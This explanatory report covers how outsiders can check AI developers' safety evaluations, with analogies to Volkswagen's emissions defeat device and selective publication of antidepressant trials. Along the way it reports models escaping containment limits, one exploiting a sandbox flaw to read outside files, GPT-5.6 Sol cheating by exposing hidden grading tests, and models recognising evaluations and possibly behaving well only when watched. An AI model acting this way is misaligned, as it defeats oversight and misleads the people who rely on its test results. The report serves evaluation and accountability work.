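# Independent verification and scientific consensus as checks on AI developers' safety evaluations and reports

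## What AI developers claim and who checks it

Frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI systems are among the most capable available, test their own systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publish their own reports of the results. Outsiders have two main ways to check those reports. In independent verification, a body with no stake in the result examines evidence that the public cannot see and establishes whether a particular claim is true, as financial auditors do with company accounts. In a consensus assessment, a panel of experts reviews all the evidence on a question and agrees on what it shows and with how much certainty, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research.

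On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. The card and the launch announcement contain many safety claims, which fall into four kinds.

Some claims are test results. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A checker could rerun the test on the same model, or read the logs and recount the attempts.

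Developers also make claims about how complete their reports are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch announcement, refers readers to the system card for "full details of our evaluation". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 makes a narrower claim, that the model matches or exceeds the cyber performance of its two predecessors on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". A reader cannot tell from that sentence whether Anthropic ran other cyber evaluations and left them out, and rerunning the published tests would not show whether it did.

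Developers also make claims about their own practices. Anthropic states that outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before release, and that it deployed the model with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The evidence for such claims consists of contracts, configuration records and statements from the people involved.

Anthropic's overall assessment is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting on goals its developer did not intend) is "low". No single test produces this rating, and it does not always follow the scores. In July, Anthropic rated overall alignment risk "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. By September 1, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had changed the rating to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three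 weeks later, Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, but the rating stayed at "low", which is worse than Opus 5's. The judgement also takes into account real incidents and doubts about the tests themselves, so someone who confirmed every score in a system card would still not have confirmed the judgement.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

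Developers make these judgements against their own safety frameworks, which are published statements of which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Internal teams first assess whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

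Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

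That finding is a judgement based on test results. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it applies the safeguards as a precaution. The threshold can also change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier system card, thezvi objected that Anthropic had made the novel-weapons threshold strictly harder to cross by narrowing it from giving threat actors significant help to replacing top specialists. According to thezvi, Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy and a clarification in the system card. Anyone who confirms that a model "does not cross the threshold" therefore has to specify which version of the threshold they mean.

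A system card accompanies each release and covers one model. A risk report is published periodically and covers all of a developer's models, including what they can do, how they might cause harm and how the safeguards fit together. In each system card, Anthropic explains whether and how the new model changes the analysis in the latest risk report. The "low" in the Opus 5.5 card comes from the August 2026 risk report, which readers need to consult to examine the reasoning.

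The reasoning about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support the last of these, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training the models actually received, and the alignment assessment.

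Laying an argument out like this lets a critic find the step it most depends on. Anthropic grades each of the four sub-claims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet it grades the claim they support "very unlikely". Several moderate lines of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they do not share a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges one possible shared flaw in the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, good behaviour in the alignment assessment and in earlier models' tests could mislead for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum calls this sort of outside scrutiny "holistic review", in which reviewers trace the chain from evidence to conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

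### Ways of checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. In an *audit*, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

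METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, evaluated Opus 5.5 to learn whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) reports that the team had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a public competition in AI research. To verify a developer's report that its model falls narrowly below a threshold, an outsider would instead rerun those particular tests to see whether the result holds. The most familiar kind of audit is the yearly one of a company's financial statements. How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditor saw, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to express this.

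The distinction affects how much a reader should infer from the announcement's statement that METR tested the model before release. METR confirms this in its own account, so the claim about a practice has outside support. But METR adds that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Its work is relevant to Anthropic's claim that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, but does not support the "low" rating for misalignment.

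It also matters who does the checking. In first-party checking, the developer examines its own work. Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 and of Mythos 5.1 in-house. In second-party checking, a customer examines a supplier. Deloitte Consulting compared two models on its own code reviews, and its chief information officer said that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of known bugs, against 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. Such a test measures what the customer wants to know, which may not be what the public wants to know. In third-party checking, such as METR's evaluation, the examiner is neither developer nor customer and has no stake in the result. METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary, but its separation from Anthropic was limited because Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

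All of this concerns particular claims by particular companies, but some doubts about a safety report are broader. A verifier who reran the containment test and got the same 85% would confirm that figure. However, Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the model often seems to suspect it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real situations hard to predict. Judging how much a model's behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour in use is a task for a consensus assessment, because it requires the whole body of research across many models and laboratories. A panel that settled that question would still not have checked whether Anthropic counted correctly.

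### The argument for outside checking

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for independent checking. In outline it runs as follows.

1. People outside the company bear much of the risk if a safety claim is wrong.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence.
3. The developer gains from a favourable account.
4. So its unchecked account is weak evidence of safety.
5. A checker who is both informed and independent can supply better evidence.

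Few people dispute that AI systems pose risks to people outside the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some systems are never released. They also describe a structural conflict of interest, because the firm deciding whether its product is too risky to release is also pursuing capability, speed and market position, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. The argument holds even when developers act in good faith, since a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts and developers have limited ability to foresee how their systems will cause harm outside the company.

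A favourable report is evidence of safety only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the system is safe than when it is not. In an invented example, a reader initially thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and its developer would publish a favourable report 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not. The report is then weak evidence, raising the reader's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If a checker would also pass a safe system 95% of the time but an unsafe one only 30% of the time, a pass would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.

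By the same reasoning, admissions in a system card deserve more weight than reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own model. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated.

Reputation and liability give developers some reason to be accurate, since a firm does not gain from a false claim if it is penalized for making it. But these penalties depend on someone discovering the falsehood, which usually happens after the harm. Brundage and colleagues add that the legal standard of care for AI is still unsettled, and that a less cautious firm can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost while nobody can tell them apart. Audit records would make liability easier to apply.

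Another objection is that outsiders lack the skill to supply better evidence. This has some force, since the Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and internal teams know their systems far better. But according to Brundage and colleagues, testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. Finding a hole in a developer's argument also takes less knowledge than building the system. The shortage of assessors still limits how much checking can happen soon.

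A developer that fears its secrets will leak may not share what an outside checker needs to be well informed. Companies already give financial auditors and penetration testers access to sensitive records under strict terms, and AI developers have begun to do the same. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and received the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. Confidentiality terms can protect secrets, but in this case they also gave OpenAI a say over what METR published.

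## What a safety test can measure

A score supports a safety claim only if the test is good, even when a checker has confirmed the score. A test is *valid* if it measures what its users say it measures, and *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result. *Measurement uncertainty* is the range of plausible true values, given the result. Scientists often express it as a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.

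An AI model can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next. Language models choose their words partly at random, and an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools) can make a mistake at any step. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which government institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other did so for 49%. With only one attempt per task, the models' scores would have depended partly on chance.

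The scores were also a less valid measure of the models' ability because the models had run into faults in the test computers, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The confidence intervals stayed wide as well. Uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, probably because more attempts at the same tasks show little about how a model would do on different ones.

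### Laboratory comparisons and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Other fields use interlaboratory comparisons to check the laboratories that do their testing. An organiser prepares a uniform material, such as a batch of water with a known amount of lead, and sends a portion to each laboratory. The laboratories measure it separately and the organiser compares the results. The organiser often gives each laboratory a z-score, which is its result minus the reference value, divided by the standard deviation that the scheme allows. Scores within 2 of zero are usually acceptable, and scores more than 3 from zero are not. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the allowed standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.75 has a z-score of 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong.

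Agreement between laboratories is evidence that a test is reliable, but laboratories that use the same flawed procedure can agree on a wrong answer. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test that was reliable in this sense.

US regulators certify a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, set out to learn whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It wanted the answer for European governments, which had growing reason to doubt that they could, and it hired engineers at West Virginia University. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, city streets and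 mountain roads in California.

On the road, one car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides, about 0.043 grams per kilometre, by a factor of 15 to 35, and another exceeded it by a factor of 5 to 20. Yet both cars stayed under the limit when they ran the official cycle in the California regulator's laboratory. Repeated runs there gave 0.022 ± 0.006 grams per kilometre for one car and 0.016 ± 0.002 for the other. The laboratory test gave consistent results but did not measure what the cars emitted on the road.

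The engineers had checked for ordinary explanations, but none of the cars showed a fault code and all had low mileage. The road tests began with warm engines, which should emit less than the cold start in the official cycle. The third car met the limit on most of the same routes and exceeded it only in the hills. Thompson and colleagues did not generalise about other vehicles because they had tested only three cars, and they did not name the makers.

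WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The ICCT gave the results to the California and federal regulators, whose routine checks had missed the problem, and alerted Volkswagen. According to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California regulator on September 3, 2015 that the cars had a "defeat device", software that switched on the full emission controls only when it detected the official test. About half a million cars in the United States had it.

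The engineers found the discrepancy by measuring the same pollutant under conditions Volkswagen had not prepared for. The project's award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Nobody had asked the engineers to look for fraud, and they did not need Volkswagen's permission because the cars were on public roads. An outsider can similarly test an AI model that is on sale, but needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

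### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

The nearest AI equivalent to a laboratory comparison is the joint exercises run by national AI safety institutes. Between October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so each institute could test an identical copy. The purpose was to learn how to test together, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes conceded that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between current models. One lesson was that minor differences in method can affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

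In its second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) examined whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones. The third exercise, which included the 79 cybersecurity tasks, also tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission.

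In the leakage tests of the third exercise, one model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. After reading the records, the Canadian team attributed the difference to lower ability rather than greater caution, because the model was less able to operate its tools in Farsi and so often failed to finish harmful tasks it had begun. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. The grading was also uncertain, since AI graders disagreed with human graders on the French tasks in 10% to 14% of fraud cases and 20% to 34% of leakage cases.

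These exercises fall short of a full laboratory comparison. In the cybersecurity tests, the institutes started from a common set-up and then each changed different settings, so the results show the effect of the settings better than they show disagreement between institutes. Most changes had little effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, while the choice of benchmark made the largest. Some joint work involves no comparison. The US and UK institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024, but NIST, the US standards agency, describes their work as "separate but complementary tests".

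The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) worked with its Korean counterpart to follow up the leakage results, and the network has published a document on best practice. A joint test can show whether institutes agree on a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, but it cannot show whether they are right, because nobody knows the model's true ability. By contrast, an organiser who prepares a water sample for laboratories to test knows how much lead is in it.

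### Scores that depend on the scoring rule and the set-up

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It used the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had from any other public model on the same test software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model put code in an interim submission to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

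| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules, while counting it as success measures how well it obtains a passing grade by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The test had few tasks of this length to begin with, since only five of its 228 are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

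METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Without a robust measurement, METR relied on expert judgement, based partly on other scores that OpenAI itself had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied with the test set-up, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that passes it each scene and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness,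 which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% on that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

ARC Prize regards both results as legitimate. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

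Harness design is one part of *elicitation*, testers' use of tools, prompts, settings and training to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning after each move and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a person who wants to misuse a model will choose the set-up that works. A developer that published only the lower score would mislead readers, even though the score was accurate.

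The test questions may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects that developers long used to report progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if every unexamined problem is sound. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

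OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce original solutions or exact details of some problems, so they had seen that material in training, a problem called contamination. Contamination raises scores while flawed tests lower them, so a reader cannot correct the scores without knowing the size of both effects. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

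OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This is possible because certain tests accept incomplete work, and models can also copy solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

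Outsiders can audit a public benchmark. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes how one person reviewed the entire set and found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. But publishing a benchmark also lets its answers leak into training data. Keeping the test secret avoids this, though outsiders then need permission to inspect it.

### A direct measurement in the laboratory

Most tests of biological risk measure how well a model answers questions, but thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 concern what people can do with a model's help. The direct way to measure this is to give a model to some novices but not others and compare what the two groups achieve in the lab.

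*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices carry out harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to build a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

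Access to a model made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with access did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access hindered people, to 2.62.

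The trial's finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that the models had no effect, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial still suggests that a benchmark score may overstate what a novice can do with a model. The models had performed strongly on biology benchmarks, in some cases better than experts, yet they gave novices at most a modest advantage. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.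 Because the trial tested novices, it may understate what a practised user could do.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier AI. The trial ran from June to August 2025, used models from mid-2025, and appeared in February 2026. A developer that must decide on a release within weeks cannot wait for a trial like this, but it can use one to learn how misleading its quicker tests are.

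### How much a clean record supports

Many safety claims concern rare failures, for which the number of runs matters a great deal. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce *n* clean runs less than 5% of the time.

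(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 clean runs support at most the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A tester needs about 30,000 clean runs to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that performs a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

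OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Zero cases in 50 independent runs would support a true rate below 6%, while zero in 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but the second would justify much more trust in an agent that works unsupervised.

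The formula also favors the developer because it assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but they sample only 30 situations. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound should be 1.25%, not 1%. The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so more runs cannot fix a test that differs from real use in important ways.

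### Showing that a capability is absent

Critics of capability testing object that a test can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test can clearly do so, but a model that fails may have had a poor prompt or a weak harness, or the testers may have given up too soon. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but changing two settings nearly tripled its score. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty when they look for undeclared material.

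The best reply is to make a smaller claim. A developer can state how much effort it made, including the tools, number of attempts, computing budget and any extra training, and claim only that the model stayed below the danger level by a certain margin with that effort. The margin should exceed what better elicitation might add. For example, if a developer considers a score of 60% dangerous and past improvements in set-up have tripled scores, a measured 20% leaves no room because it could rise to 60%, whereas a measured 10% would rise to only 30% with the same improvement.

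Testers can check part of this by increasing their effort until the score stops rising. In the institutes' third joint exercise, doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no additional successes. But that result shows a plateau for only one kind of effort, and doesn't show what the models could do with a harness that has better memory.

Time also limits the effort testers can make. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary. A limited claim based on four days of testing may be true but reveal little about what a determined group could do in a year. The margin is a forecast of how much more other people could get the model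 to do, and better tools can use it up without any change to the model, so the claim also needs an expiry date.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If it can tell them apart, it may behave well only when it expects someone to be watching, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. This can happen without the developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests.

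Suppose an unsafe system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves like a safe one in those. The previous section's invented checker, who passed 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, would then pass this system 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%, of the time. A pass would raise a reader's confidence in safety from 50% to only about 52%, instead of 76%. Repeating the test 30,000 times would not help, since the runs would measure how the system behaves when it recognises a test.

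A model that recognizes it may be in a test could still behave as it would otherwise, so recognition alone does not prove deception. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings outside the test. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

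METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more concerned, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, the score alone cannot show whether a fall from 48% to 0% means that a model is better behaved or better at recognising the test. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide.

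## What a published safety report shows and leaves out

A safety report can mislead even when its tests are sound and its numbers are correct, because the developer decides what goes into it. *Selective reporting* means choosing what to report based on how the results turned out. A developer might run several tests and leave out the ones that went badly, or decide what counts as passing after seeing the result.

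In an invented example, a model "passes" a test if it scores low enough to appear below a capability threshold. A model that is actually above the threshold has a 20% chance of passing any one version of the test. If the developer runs five independent versions, the chance that the model fails all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

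A reader who sees only the pass cannot tell how many versions of the test the developer ran. Suppose the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be under or over the threshold, and that a model under it passes each version 95% of the time, while a model over it passes each version 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the developer ran only one version, a pass should raise the reader's confidence that the model is under the threshold from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the developer ran five versions and would have published any pass, that confidence should rise only to about 1/(1 + 0.67), or 60%, because a model over the threshold has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of the five.

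The missing results could reverse the conclusion. A model under the threshold would pass one version and fail four only about 3 times in 100,000, compared with 41% of the time for a model over it. A reader who saw the one pass and four failures would conclude that the model was almost certainly over the threshold. In practice, versions of a test tend to resemble one another, so the chance that a model over the threshold passes at least one is lower than 67%, but it is still higher than 20% unless the versions are so alike that the model passes all of them or none.

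### The antidepressant trials

Medical researchers call this problem reporting bias. Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim (2022), in *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, warn that it can distort the apparent balance between a treatment's risks and benefits and so lead doctors to make poor decisions. It is hard to measure because researchers can count missing results only if they have a second record that contains them.

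The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a record for drugs sold in the United States. A company that wants approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency, including the failures. The FDA also receives each trial's plan before the trial begins, so the company cannot hide the trial or change its main outcome later. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

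The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA judged 38 positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo, and journals published all but one of these. But *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that 23 of the 74 trials never reached a journal. Of the trials the FDA did not judge positive, only 11% appeared in a journal with a result that matched the agency's. Companies left most of the others unpublished, and some appeared in journals as successes.

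The omissions made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner's group measured each drug's effect as the average difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. The effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, though the antidepressants still beat the placebo in the full data.

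### What trial registration has and has not cured

Medicine's main remedy is to have researchers register each trial in a public database before it starts. They enter its design and main outcome, so that others can notice if the results never appear or the outcome changes. The US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

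Reporting checklists help readers notice what a published article omits, such as the patients who dropped out. Under CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, authors should define the main outcome, disclose any change to it after the trial began and account for every participant. Readers can use a registry to find out whether a whole trial is missing.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, journals accurately reported all 15 that the FDA had judged positive and 7 of the other 15, or 47%, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted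 only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

Six of the 30 trials remained unpublished. Five of them were negative trials of vilazodone, so a doctor who searched the journals would have found only the drug's two positive trials. The researchers' list gives registry numbers for 22 trials, all of them published, and for none of the six unpublished ones. This fits the view that registration makes a trial harder to hide, though the numbers are small and the unregistered trials may differ in other ways.

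Two trials of desvenlafaxine were registered, but their publication still misled readers. The FDA had judged both trials negative, and they appeared in a journal only as a single article that pooled them. The article also departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out in the main analysis, and the pooled result was statistically significant. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would not have made it significant. The pooled result was in the abstract, while the two negative results first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Registration had made the trials visible, but someone still had to compare the article with the original plan to find the change in method.

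Enforcement is also weak. Turner and colleagues report that the US government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and that many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. They think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway. Their study covers how well drugs work, so it cannot show whether companies have become more open about harm. They favour Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

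### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

To repeat Turner's study for AI, a researcher would need a full list of the evaluations each developer planned and ran, which system cards do not provide. Most work on AI reporting has instead dealt with missing detail about the tests developers do publish, which is the problem CONSORT addresses.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer should state:

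- what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- how many questions the test has and how it was graded;
- which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were on;
- how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is;
- how people performed on the same test, or why no such comparison was feasible;
- what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance;
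- how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over them.

Several of these details can change the meaning of a score. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In its report on the model o3, OpenAI used a public biology benchmark but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but readers can understand the change only if the developer documents it well.

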